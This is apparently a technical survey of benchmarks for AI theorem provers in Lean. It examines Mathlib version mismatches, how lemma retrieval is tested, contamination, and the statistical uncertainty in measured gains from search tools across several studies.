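A benchmark compiles against a pinned version of Mathlib, which may be older than the model's training data. If that version predates the late-2024 renaming of `LocalRing` to `IsLocalRing`, a model that learned the new name will use it and get an unknown identifier error from Lean. Deprecation markers don't help, because they only keep old names working in newer versions. An invented lemma produces the same error, so the model's use of a newer name looks like a hallucination.

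Benchmark statements also change between versions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. One exercise concerns perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points. Mathlib had no `Perfect` predicate when ProofNet came out, so the original statement spells out the property using closed sets and cluster points. A later version uses `Perfect`, which comes with many lemmas. The two statements are mathematically equivalent, but a prover must prove the equivalence before it can apply the `Perfect` lemmas to the older statement. In the original library it can't use them at all, because `Perfect` isn't defined there.

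Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list five widely used variants of miniF2F and note that papers often don't identify which one they used. Two published miniF2F scores may therefore be based on different theorem statements and different libraries.

The damage from a version gap depends on its length. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), a study of a very large Lean proof, compares two builds whose Mathlib versions are 153 commits apart. Of 69,633 external names in the older build, only 16 were missing from the newer one. This counts old names that disappeared, but the problem for an up-to-date model is new names that an old version lacks. Small changes can also break a whole project. When the maintainers of an archive described in *Lean Pool* (2026) tested 59 projects on the next Lean release, 44 failed to compile.

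Updating the benchmark removes the penalty and is easiest when the problems are self-contained. *Lean Refactor* (2026) reports tests on PutnamBench proofs under three Lean versions and explains that research projects were unsuitable because changing the version breaks them. Self-contained statements can still need repair. *FormalRx* (2026) cites a competition problem about complex roots that no longer compiles under Lean 4.24.0 because it uses `Complex.abs`, which Mathlib has replaced with the general norm.

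### Lemmas that no training proof used

Yang and colleagues' 2023 LeanDojo benchmark was an early attempt to require unseen lemmas. They had noticed that randomly splitting theorems into training and test sets rewards copying. For example, two neighboring theorems in Mathlib's quaternion file, `conj_conj_mul` and `conj_mul_conj`, have the same proof, so a model trained on one can prove the other from memory.

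Their alternative, the novel-premises split, reserves 2,000 of the 98,734 theorems for testing. The human proof of each test theorem uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. ReProver has to find that premise in the library. The table shows the share of theorems each prover proved in one attempt of up to ten minutes.

| Prover | Random split | Novel-premises split |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a tactic without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
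| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without search | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

The theorems in the second column must also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliar premises. The success rate of `tidy` fell by more than three quarters, even though it learns nothing from training proofs and so no premise is more novel to it than another. One probable reason is that all of the proofs in the second column need a premise, while the random split includes theorems whose proofs need none.

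Search raised the share of theorems ReProver proved by 3.6 percentage points on the random split and 3.1 on the novel-premise split, so it did not help more when the premise was novel. Without search, ReProver still proved 23.2% of the theorems in the novel-premise split. It may have guessed some premise names, and some theorems have a second proof that avoids the novel premise.

A premise counts as "novel" here if none of the training proofs used it, even if it has been in Mathlib for years. A general model such as GPT-4 may have been trained on the test proofs, since many of them were public before its training cutoff.

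### New projects with the context supplied

Hu and colleagues selected the theorems in miniCTX partly by date. The benchmark has 762 theorems, half of them for testing. Many come from projects that began in late 2023 or early 2024, such as the formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), and use definitions and lemmas from the same project. Another 100 theorems entered Mathlib after March 2024. For these, only the theorem has to be new, so its proof may rely entirely on old lemmas.

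The prompt includes the file's contents up to the theorem, so the model doesn't have to search for lemmas from the same file. This context raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.7% to 27.1%. To supply lemmas from other files, Hu and colleagues ran LeanDojo's search model and added its first 20 results to the prompt. They left Mathlib out of this search because the models already used its lemmas well.

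GPT-4o averaged 26.8% with the added search results, about the same as without them. On 43 PFR theorems that rely heavily on other files, its success rate rose from 34.9% to 39.5%, or two more theorems. On the same theorems, the success rate of the prover trained to read the preceding file fell from 44.2% to 16.3%. The extra lemmas may have hurt its performance because its training had not included search results and it read only about 1,000 tokens of context.

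In an experiment on one PFR file, GPT-4o proved 9.4% of the theorems when given the file's definitions, 22.4% when also given the statements of earlier lemmas, and 34.1% when given the proofs of those lemmas as well. About half of the gain therefore came from the proofs, which the model could imitate and which a search engine that returns only statements would not provide.

Selecting theorems by date also stops working over time, because newer models may have trained on them. Only models trained before April 2024 are certain not to have seen the Mathlib theorems in miniCTX. Hu and colleagues therefore planned to update the benchmark regularly, using a tool that extracts new theorems automatically.

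VeriSoftBench applies the same idea to software verification. It has 500 theorems from 23 projects on subjects such as compilers and cryptographic circuits. On average, a theorem depends directly or indirectly on 38 items from other files in its project. The models had eight attempts, and all except Goedel-Prover-V2 also had up to three rounds of repair using Lean's error messages.

Xin and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt. The curated prompt contains the definitions behind the theorem and the lemmas from other files that the human proof uses. The full prompt contains the whole repository. If the repository is too long for the model, the curated items go in first and other declarations fill the remaining space.

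| Model | Curated context | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Both prompts contain the curated lemmas, so the difference between the columns reflects how well a model picks them out of a long text. None of the models had a search tool. A model that relied on search could score lower than in the second column, because the search can miss a lemma.

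A side experiment gives some idea of how much missing lemmas reduce the proof rate. The two standard prompts leave out lemmas stated earlier in the theorem's own file, even those that the human proof uses. On a subset of 100 theorems, Gemini 3 Pro proved 41% without these lemmas and 65% with them. This difference is about four times that between the curated and full prompts, although the subset is not a random sample of the benchmark.

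The benchmark from Xin and colleagues tests project-specific material, which is often unfamiliar to the models. But the projects are public, so the researchers can't rule out that the models saw them in training.

### Familiar mathematics with unfamiliar definitions

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same mathematics with two sets of definitions. It takes 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch, including the natural numbers, and pairs each exercise with an equivalent statement that uses Mathlib's definitions. People with a background in analysis and Lean checked the pairs.

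Specialized provers had 128 attempts at each exercise and general models had eight.

| Model | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 41.3% | 69.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 60.7% |

Across the specialized provers, the average drop was 26 percentage points, and its size depended strongly on how many of the textbook's own definitions an exercise needed. The two versions were about equally hard when an exercise needed none of them. For exercises that needed ten or more, the average success rate was 6% on Tao's version and 53% on Mathlib's.

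Taylor, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the provers can't reason well with unfamiliar definitions in the prompt. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two versions also differ in which lemmas are available. The prompt includes the definitions needed to state the exercise but omits other textbook results that would help prove it.

One example is an exercise on backward induction, which assumes that a property holds for n, and for m whenever it holds for m + 1, and asks for a proof that it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. In the Mathlib version, it could use existing lemmas about order and addition. In Tao's version, m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, and the prover had to prove the basic facts about ≤ on its own. A human expert would also need longer to prove Tao's version.

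TaoBench therefore measures the effect of losing a library together with the effect of unfamiliarity. Letting the prover search the rest of Tao's textbook would help separate the two, because those facts about order would then be available under new names.

### Choosing a lemma and building a proof

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, wrote a lemma library specially for their test. Their problems are equations that mix arithmetic with operations on the individual bits of 32-bit numbers. A simple example is

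```
x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 · (x AND y)
```

For x = 5 and y = 3, XOR keeps the bits where the two numbers differ and gives 6, while AND keeps the bits they share and gives 1. The right side is 6 + 2 = 8. The test equations are much longer, with about a dozen terms. A computer can check them easily, and the library contains every lemma needed to prove the 100 linear ones step by step.

The models were tested with and without the library and had 16 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proved 12 of the 100 linear equations with the library and none without it. OpenAI's o4-mini proved 2 with it and 4 without it. Of the six other models, one proved a single equation and the rest proved none.

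Zhang and colleagues then split ten of the proofs into 356 single steps and asked two models to choose the right library lemma for each. o4-mini chose correctly in 352 cases and DeepSeek-Prover in 258, although o4-mini was worse at proving theorems. If o4-mini made independent errors at this rate, it would complete a 36-step proof about two thirds of the time, but its actual rate was 2%. However, the single-step task also gave the model the equation that the step should produce, which it has to produce itself in a real proof.

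Even DeepSeek-Prover's 12 proofs may not show that it used the new lemmas. Zhang and colleagues print one successful proof in which the model copied in a series of lemmas, then finished with an automated tactic that used none of them.

Other benchmarks deliberately remove search. *TheoremBench* (2026) adds the earlier results that a proof needs to the theorem's statement as extra hypotheses. For MathlibLemma, Liu, Xie and colleagues prohibit retrieval tools so that the quality of a search engine doesn't affect the comparison between models. Both are reasonable ways to study proving, but neither can show whether a prover would have found the results it needed.

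### How scoring rules change a retrieval result

Benchmarks that score only the search avoid these complications, but their scores depend on which lemmas count as candidates and which count as correct. *CSLibPremiseBench* (Ji, 2026) examines both rules for CSLib, a young Lean library for computer science. The benchmark has 801 theorems and tests whether the search finds the CSLib lemmas that each proof uses, not whether a prover can then complete the proof.

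BM25, a standard keyword ranking, found 52.4% of the correct lemmas in its first ten results. Adding a simple score for shared names and symbols raised this to 52.8%. Ji's most elaborate method, which also uses imports between files and how close lemmas are in the library, found 52.2%. It ranked the first correct lemma slightly higher than the other two methods did, but its lead over the keyword-and-symbol method was within the margin of error.

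Keywords probably work well here because theorems in a young library use the same new terms as the lemmas used to prove them. Ji did not test embedding models or trained premise selectors, so the result doesn't show that keywords would beat them.

The next table shows how the search scored when Ji changed which lemmas it could return. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which average 1 for each theorem whose first correct lemma is at rank 1, 0.5 for each at rank 2, and so on. All three rows use the same 781 theorems.

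| Lemmas the search may return | Average number | Keywords | Keywords, symbols and library structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the file or in imported files | 153 | 0.512 | 0.525 |
| Also earlier ones from the same area of CSLib | 353 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| All earlier ones in CSLib | 1,002 | 0.465 | 0.514 |

Under the strictest rule, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Under the loosest rule, the difference is 0.049, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.064. A researcher who tested only one of these rules would therefore conclude either that library structure hardly matters or that it is worth using, depending on the rule. The import rule already removes distant lemmas, so structural scores can improve retrieval less.

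The labels add further uncertainty. Ji counts a lemma as correct if its name appears in the text of the human proof. In a sample of 300 theorems, Ji found that only 462 of the 958 lemmas labeled correct (48.2%) also appeared in the full proofs that Lean built from the text.

Fewer than half of the labels may be wrong, because the check itself missed some dependencies. Some labels do name lemmas the proof didn't need, since a proof can list a lemma for the simplifier that the simplifier then doesn't use. The labels also omit lemmas that a tactic found without the author naming them. With labels this rough, a half-point difference between two search methods is weak evidence of which one would help a prover more.

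### What a clean test would need

To measure whether search makes up for a training cutoff, a benchmark would need theorems whose proofs depend on lemmas that became public after the cutoff. The theorem's own date is not enough, because a recent theorem may need only older lemmas. A lemma may also have been public for months in a pull request or another project before Mathlib accepted it, so the acceptance date can mislead.

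The search index and the library version pinned by the project must both contain the new lemmas, and researchers have to check this for each lemma. Otherwise, a lemma missing from the index looks like one the tool ranked badly, as happened with Lean Finder on the full MathlibQR set.

The test also needs a comparison group of theorems that depend on older lemmas and are equally hard to prove. Without one, a score can fall because the theorems are harder rather than because the lemmas are new, as the steep fall in `tidy`'s score on LeanDojo shows. New lemmas are also rarely used, so the older lemmas should be rarely used too. Otherwise, the comparison would not separate the effect of recency from that of obscurity.

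Researchers would then run the same prover on both groups with and without search. Suppose search raised the prover's success rate from 25% to 40% on the new-lemma theorems and from 40% to 45% on the others. The gains would be 15 and 5 points, and the 10-point difference would be an estimate of how much search compensates for the cutoff.

No benchmark published in 2026 appears to do all of this. SorryDB comes closest to providing a steady supply of new material. Letson and colleagues collect unfinished proofs, marked `sorry`, from 78 active Lean projects. The January 2026 snapshot has 5,663 tasks, and they used 1,000 recent ones for testing. They plan a new snapshot every six months. The tasks were still open when they collected them, so there was usually no published solution for a model to memorize.

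For the same reason, nobody knows in advance which lemmas a task needs, or whether the statement is provable. Some tasks need no new lemma. One is to prove that if a random process is right-continuous with left limits, so is its squared norm, and the successful proof works directly from the definition. Another task needed a lemma about integrability that Mathlib already had.

The other candidates also lack at least one part. MathlibMPR's 69 theorems are newer than the search indexes, so the engines can only find lemmas older than the theorems. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents can use Loogle but are instructed to expect missing lemmas and build what they need.

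| Benchmark | Is the material certain to be newer than the model? | Does the prover have to search? | Is there a matched familiar version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanDojo, novel premises | No | Yes | No |
| miniCTX | Only for models trained before the 2024 cutoff | No, the context is supplied | No |
| VeriSoftBench | No | No, the lemmas are in the prompt | No |
| TaoBench | No | No, the definitions are in the prompt | Yes |
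| Custom lemma library | Yes, written for the study | No, the library is in the prompt | No |
| SorryDB | Not checked | Optional | No |

Much of the necessary data is already available. The extraction tool for miniCTX records when each theorem entered its project and how many premises its proof takes from the same file and from other files. Researchers would still have to find out when each premise was added, keep the theorems with a premise newer than the model, and find older theorems to match them.

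## How much search raises proof success

How much search helps a prover depends on how well the prover does without it. In one test that varied only the search, the best retriever raised a model's success rate from 4% to 20%. In a later test on the same problems with a newer model, one search engine lowered the rate from 34% to 27%.

Both tests used FATE-H, a set of 100 formal algebra problems from textbooks, PhD qualifying exams and research papers. It is the middle level of the FATE series, between FATE-M, which consists of textbook exercises, and FATE-X, whose problems go beyond Mathlib's coverage. Mathlib therefore probably contains most of the lemmas that a FATE-H proof needs.

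### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fixed loop

Gao and colleagues tested six search settings in the same loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a proof and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the model receives Lean's error messages and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The model has no tools of its own. The loop runs the searches and adds the results to the prompt, so searches don't count as attempts. They report one result per setting for FATE-H and for 50 of the MathlibMPR theorems.

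| Search setting | When the search runs | FATE-H, solved of 100 | MathlibMPR, solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 4 | 2 |
| LeanStateSearch | Every round | 7 | 3 |
| Lean Finder | After a failed attempt | 12 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, standard mode | After a failed attempt | 14 | 5 |
| INF-X-Retriever | Every round | 16 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, reasoning mode | Before the first attempt, then standard mode after each failure | 20 | 7 |

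Proof success was higher with every retriever than without one. Without retrieval, if a model writes `MonoidHom.ker_normal`, Lean reports only that the name doesn't exist. The model then has to guess until it produces `MonoidHom.normal_ker`, or find a proof that avoids the lemma. If reasoning mode had no effect, the probability of a difference as large as 4 against 20 would be about 0.001.

INF-X-Retriever supplies lemmas before the first proof attempt, while Lean Finder and standard mode search only after an attempt fails. INF-X-Retriever's small lead over those two may therefore come from the extra search rather than from better search results.

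Gao and colleagues repeated three of the FATE-H settings with a weaker prover, Kimi K2 Instruct. It solved 1 problem without retrieval, 8 with standard mode and 12 with reasoning mode. Reasoning mode thus added 11 problems, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5. ReProver, a much smaller model from 2023, gained only about three percentage points from search on its own benchmark. A weak prover doesn't necessarily gain the most, because it may fail to complete the proof even when it has the right lemmas.

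### What the proof sketch may have added

In reasoning mode, the prover receives both the lemmas and the proof sketch used to find them before its first attempt, while the other retrievers supply only lemmas. The result for reasoning mode therefore does not measure lemma search alone. Gao and colleagues report no run with the sketch alone, so the share of the gain that comes from the sketch is unknown.

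Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the sketches and the proofs, so the sketches did not bring in knowledge from a stronger model, but they gave the prover extra time to plan. The judge also rejected plans that Mathlib didn't seem to support, and the model revised them. When Gao and colleagues turned off these revisions and gave the prover the first sketch with its lemmas, it solved 16 problems. They describe this as a two-point lead over INF-X-Retriever, but the prover also solved 16 with INF-X-Retriever and no sketch.

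*AutoformBench*, a benchmark of 341 advanced formalization tasks, provides some indirect evidence on whether proof plans help. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with access to the textbook's proof and 200 without it. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with the proof and 133 without it. Neither difference is statistically significant. Both models are newer than Sonnet 4.5 and can probably plan most of these proofs themselves, so a sketch could still have helped Sonnet 4.5 more.

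### Could 20 against 16 be chance?

Reasoning mode's lead of four problems over INF-X-Retriever could easily be chance. Treating the two results as independent samples of 100 problems, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.58. If the two settings were equally good, more than half of such experiments would produce a gap at least this large.

That test is not very sensitive, because it ignores that both settings were tested on the same problems. A paired test would use only the problems that exactly one setting solved. The paper doesn't list these problems, but the totals limit the possible results of a paired test.

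The best case for reasoning mode is that it solved all 16 of INF-X-Retriever's problems and four more. If the settings were equally good, each of the four would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that all four would favor the same setting is

```
2 · (1/2)⁴ = 0.125
```

Any other overlap gives a higher p-value. For example, if reasoning mode solved five problems that INF-X-Retriever missed, and INF-X-Retriever solved one that reasoning mode missed, the p-value would be 0.22. The p-value therefore cannot fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, whichever problems each one solved.

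The MathlibMPR results are even less certain. In the same best case, the increase from 2 to 7 gives a p-value of 0.0625, so these 50 theorems alone can't establish that reasoning mode helps. They are still useful because they all entered Mathlib more than six months after Sonnet 4.5's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorized their proofs. The lemmas in those proofs may be older than the cutoff.

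### Gemini 3 Pro on category theory

*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai et al., 2025) tested search on 100 theorems in category theory, where proofs depend heavily on the library's general definitions. The theorems cover topics such as adjunctions, limits and monads. One states that some functor lifts limits but is not faithful. Without tools, the best of five general models, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 12 of the 100 theorems with four attempts at each.

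Xu and colleagues then built LeanBridge, an agent that uses LeanExplore. It first searches for the theorem's plain-language statement and then takes up to four steps. In each step, the model can submit a proof for Lean to check. From the second step on, it can search again instead.

They ran Gemini 3 Pro in this loop with and without LeanExplore to separate the effect of search from that of Lean's feedback. Without search, the model could use only its memory and Lean's error messages.

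| Difficulty | Problems | Four separate attempts, no loop | Loop without search | Loop with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Medium | 40 | 5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| High | 40 | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| All | 100 | 8% | 12% | 20% |

Search raised the number of medium problems solved from three to seven, and the number of hardest problems solved from zero to one. Xu and colleagues conclude that retrieval is indispensable here, but they report only one result per version. A paired test of 12 against 20 solved problems would give a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.2, depending on how many problems both versions solved. Search probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

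The table's breakdown by difficulty could also understate how much search helps on hard problems. Half of each problem's difficulty score came from how the five models performed on it in LeanBridge with search turned on. If Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem only because it could search, that success lowered the problem's difficulty score and may have moved it to an easier group. The overall increase from 12 to 20 doesn't depend on how the problems were grouped.

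Search could fix only some of the errors in the failed proofs. In one problem, a model repeatedly called `Functor.image_preimage`, which does not exist, and a search might have led it to the right name. In another, Mathlib lacked a necessary intermediate lemma, so better search would not have supplied it. The model tried to have Lean infer the fact automatically, and when this failed, it wrote comments in place of a proof.

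### When a proof needs few library lemmas

Search added almost nothing on competition problems. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that first asks a model for five complete proofs of each theorem. If all five fail, it keeps the steps that Lean accepted and asks the model to finish from there. In this second phase, a keyword retriever suggests Mathlib lemmas for the current goal. When Lean reports an unknown name, the retriever also returns the most similar existing names.

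The system was tested on the 244 miniF2F test problems with two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Its components were then removed one at a time, with one run per variant.

| Version | Claude Haiku 5.5, solved | GPT-6 Luna, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 212 | 202 |
| Without the retriever | 211 | 201 |
| Without Lean's error messages and the rejected attempts | 208 | 197 |

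Three runs of the full system differed by up to two theorems, so a loss of one theorem can't be distinguished from no effect. With both models, Lean's messages mattered more than the retriever.

The reasons for failure help explain this. Haiku 5.5 left 69 theorems unproved after its first five attempts. For 46 of them, at least one attempt stopped at an arithmetic step that Lean's automation could not complete. Invented lemma names appeared in attempts at only 14. The retriever corrected some of these names, including one in a proof of Fermat's little theorem, but without it the model could often rewrite the failed step to need no named lemma.

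Search may also have little to offer in proofs about programs. In one task that Gloeckle and colleagues gave to WybeCoder, their agent for writing programs and proving them correct, the program adds the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. To prove that the result is correct, the agent had to find a formula that holds after each pass through the loop:

```
15 · acc = i · (2i − 1) · (2i + 1) · (12i² − 7)
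```

Here `acc` is the running total and `i` is the number of terms added. After two passes, the total is 1 + 81 = 82, and both sides equal 1,230. The agent then needed an 82-line proof that this formula agrees with the one in the specification. That identity is specific to this exercise, so Mathlib is unlikely to contain it. An automated solver also handles many of WybeCoder's simpler goals, which leaves fewer goals where search could help.

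### Claude Code with Sonnet 5

Lu and colleagues returned to FATE-H with a stronger prover, Claude Code running Sonnet 5. They compared four semantic search engines with no semantic engine, using the same instructions and tool interface. In every setting, the agent could compile its proofs, search the project's files with `grep`, and spend up to $1 per problem. They ran each setting three times.

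| Semantic engine | Mean number solved of 100 | Standard deviation | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanExplore | 27.3 | 0.6 | $98 |
| Lean Finder | 30.7 | 1.2 | $97 |
| None | 34.0 | 1.0 | $94 |
| LeanSearch v2 with reranker | 36.0 | 1.0 | $92 |
| Lean Finder V2 | 39.3 | 1.2 | $90 |

The best engine raised the result by about five problems, while the worst lowered it by almost seven. Both differences are much larger than the variation between runs, so they would probably appear again on the same 100 problems. The two-problem gain from LeanSearch v2 is less certain. The standard deviations don't measure how the results would change on other problems, and 100 problems from a single field of mathematics are a small basis for ranking engines in general.

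A full run could cost at most $100, and every setting used at least $90, so many attempts must have ended at or near the limit. The settings that solved more problems cost less, presumably because an agent stops once it has a proof but otherwise tends to spend the rest of its dollar. With a budget this tight, each search leaves less money for writing and compiling.

The engines rank in the same order by proof success as they do on MathlibQR, the benchmark of short queries. This suggests that search quality affects proof success, although four engines are too few to predict how much a given improvement would help. Sonnet 5 did better without any of these engines than with Lean Finder, but worse than with LeanSearch v2, so for this agent and budget, an engine had to be better than Lean Finder to improve its results.

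### AutoformBench without Loogle

*AutoformBench* tests even stronger agents and gives them a far larger budget, up to $200 per task. The tasks come from 24 advanced textbooks and other sources, in fields that include number theory, Lie groups and statistics. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and the agent has to write the proofs and any missing theory.

The researchers removed tools from two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on a balanced sample of 72 tasks. On the full set of 341 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 201 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved 179, compared with 152 for Sonnet 5. Each agent ran on the sample three times with all tools and once in each of the other settings.

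| Tools | Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved of 72 | GPT-5.6 Sol, solved of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 38, 36 and 38 | 43, 44 and 43 |
| No Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| No project build | 24 | 39 |
| No way to run Lean | 1 | 4 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Heavy use of a tool doesn't show that an agent needs it. With all tools available, Sol called Loogle a median of 62 times per run and Gemini about 47. Without Loogle, Sol solved as many problems as in its best run with all tools, and Gemini solved one fewer than in its worst.

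This experiment removed only Loogle, so the agents could still search and read files, and they did so much more often. Sol's median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55 per run, and Gemini's from 20 to 40. The agents could also run Lean, so its search tactics, such as `exact?`, were presumably still available. To measure the value of search as a whole, researchers would have to block all these alternatives at once while still letting the agents compile their work.

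The choice of tasks also limited how much Loogle could help. The researchers chose theorems that go beyond what Mathlib directly covers, so that agents would have to build missing theory instead of finding a finished result. Existing lemmas are still useful as building blocks, but most of the work is writing new definitions and lemmas. In the 281 tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the benchmark, 94% of the code that the final results depend on consists of supporting definitions and lemmas that the model wrote itself.

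In one attempt at Bézout's theorem, using the benchmark's standard setup, Opus 5 called Loogle 55 times, added 442 lines and left the central part unfinished. In another, using Claude Code, it called Loogle only 38 times but wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof.

### Why Lean Finder helped in one test and hurt in the other

With Lean Finder, Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 FATE-H problems instead of 4, but Sonnet 5 solved about 31 instead of 34. The Sonnet 4.5 result comes from a single run, but all the other retrievers in that test also helped, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

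This could happen without the engine's results getting worse. LeanSearch v2's standard mode did better than Lean Finder in both tests, by two problems in the first and about five in the second. The prover without semantic search changed the most, going from solving 4 problems to 34. Lean Finder helped a prover that had no other way to look up a lemma, but it was less useful than the methods Sonnet 5 already had.

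The tests differ in several ways that could produce this pattern.

| Test | What the prover had without the search tool | Limit per problem | Did searching use up the limit? | Change with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, FATE-H | Memory and Lean's errors | Eight rounds | No | +3 to +16 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, LeanCat | Memory and Lean's errors | Four steps | Yes, after the first search | +8 of 100 |
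| VERITAS, miniF2F | Memory, Lean's errors and automated tactics | Up to ten rounds in the second phase | No | +1 of 244 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5, FATE-H | Memory, Lean and text search | $1 | Yes | −7 to +5 of 100 |
| AutoformBench | Memory, Lean and file search | $200 | Yes, but agents rarely reached it | −1 to +3 of 72 |

Sonnet 5 is newer than Sonnet 4.5 and probably remembers more of Mathlib, so it should need fewer searches. Lu and colleagues changed the model, the agent and the tools together from the earlier test, so the results can't show how much memory contributed. Memory alone is not enough even for strong models, at least on harder problems. On the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 in one attempt without tools and 163 as an agent. The one-attempt version also lacked Lean's feedback, so this gap does not measure the effect of search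 alone.

FATE-H also favors recall from training. Jiang and colleagues published it in 2025, so most of the lemmas its problems need were probably in Mathlib before Sonnet 5's training ended. On theorems that need newer lemmas, the agent without a semantic engine might score below 34%, and a good engine with a current index could help more.

Text search is probably an important part of the explanation. Sonnet 4.5 could correct `MonoidHom.ker_normal` only by guessing. Claude Code can search the source files for lines that contain both "ker" and "normal", then copy the right name from the project's own version. For a prover with `grep`, a semantic engine is useful mainly when the wording of the lemma is hard to guess. The increase in file reads on AutoformBench supports this explanation, since it shows agents replacing one kind of search with another. Running Sonnet 5 on FATE-H with `grep`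 turned off would test the explanation directly. If text search is the reason, Lean Finder should then raise the success rate again.

Both provers received Lean's error messages, so feedback alone can't explain why Lean Finder's effect reversed. Sonnet 4.5 solved only four problems without retrieval, even with eight rounds of feedback. But Claude Code can compile small pieces of a proof as often as its budget allows, which makes guessing more productive.

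Search also needs feedback from Lean to be useful. When the AutoformBench agents had Loogle but could not run Lean, they solved 1 and 4 of the 72 tasks. Without Lean, an agent can't check whether a lemma it finds fits the goal.

In the loop with Sonnet 4.5, searches did not reduce the number of attempts, though a bad result made the prompt longer and could mislead the model. In Claude Code, searching and reading the results used part of the same one-dollar budget that the agent needed for the proof. This explains how adding a search tool can lower the success rate even though the agent may ignore its results.

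The budget on AutoformBench was 200 times as large. On the full benchmark, only 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 140 failed runs and 2 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 162 ran out of money. Inefficient searching therefore did little to lower these agents' success rates.

A tight budget hurts most when many of the search results are irrelevant. All four engines in the Claude Code test had the same budget, but only the two weaker ones lowered the success rate. On LeanCat, Gemini 3 Pro's score still rose from 12 to 20 problems with LeanExplore, the weakest of the four. Gemini had no text search in that test, so even an engine that often fails to find the right lemma was better than memory alone.

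The library version may also have contributed. LeanCat's proofs compile against Mathlib v4.19.0, the version LeanExplore indexed in May 2025. If LeanExplore's index still had that version during the test, the names it returned would have existed in the project. In the Claude Code test, an engine whose index didn't match FATE-H's Mathlib version could have returned names that failed to compile.

Search is most likely to help when the needed lemma exists, the prover doesn't remember it and can't easily find it another way, and the results are worth the resources used to get them. MiniF2F problems often don't meet the first condition because they depend more on calculation than on library lemmas. AutoformBench agents have other ways to search. Sonnet 4.5 on FATE-H met all the conditions, partly because the test didn't count the resources used for retrieval against the prover.

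That exemption matters most for reasoning mode, which produced the largest gain. According to Gao and colleagues, one run costs about $1.10 per theorem. The search alone therefore costs more than Claude Code could spend on an entire problem in the later test.
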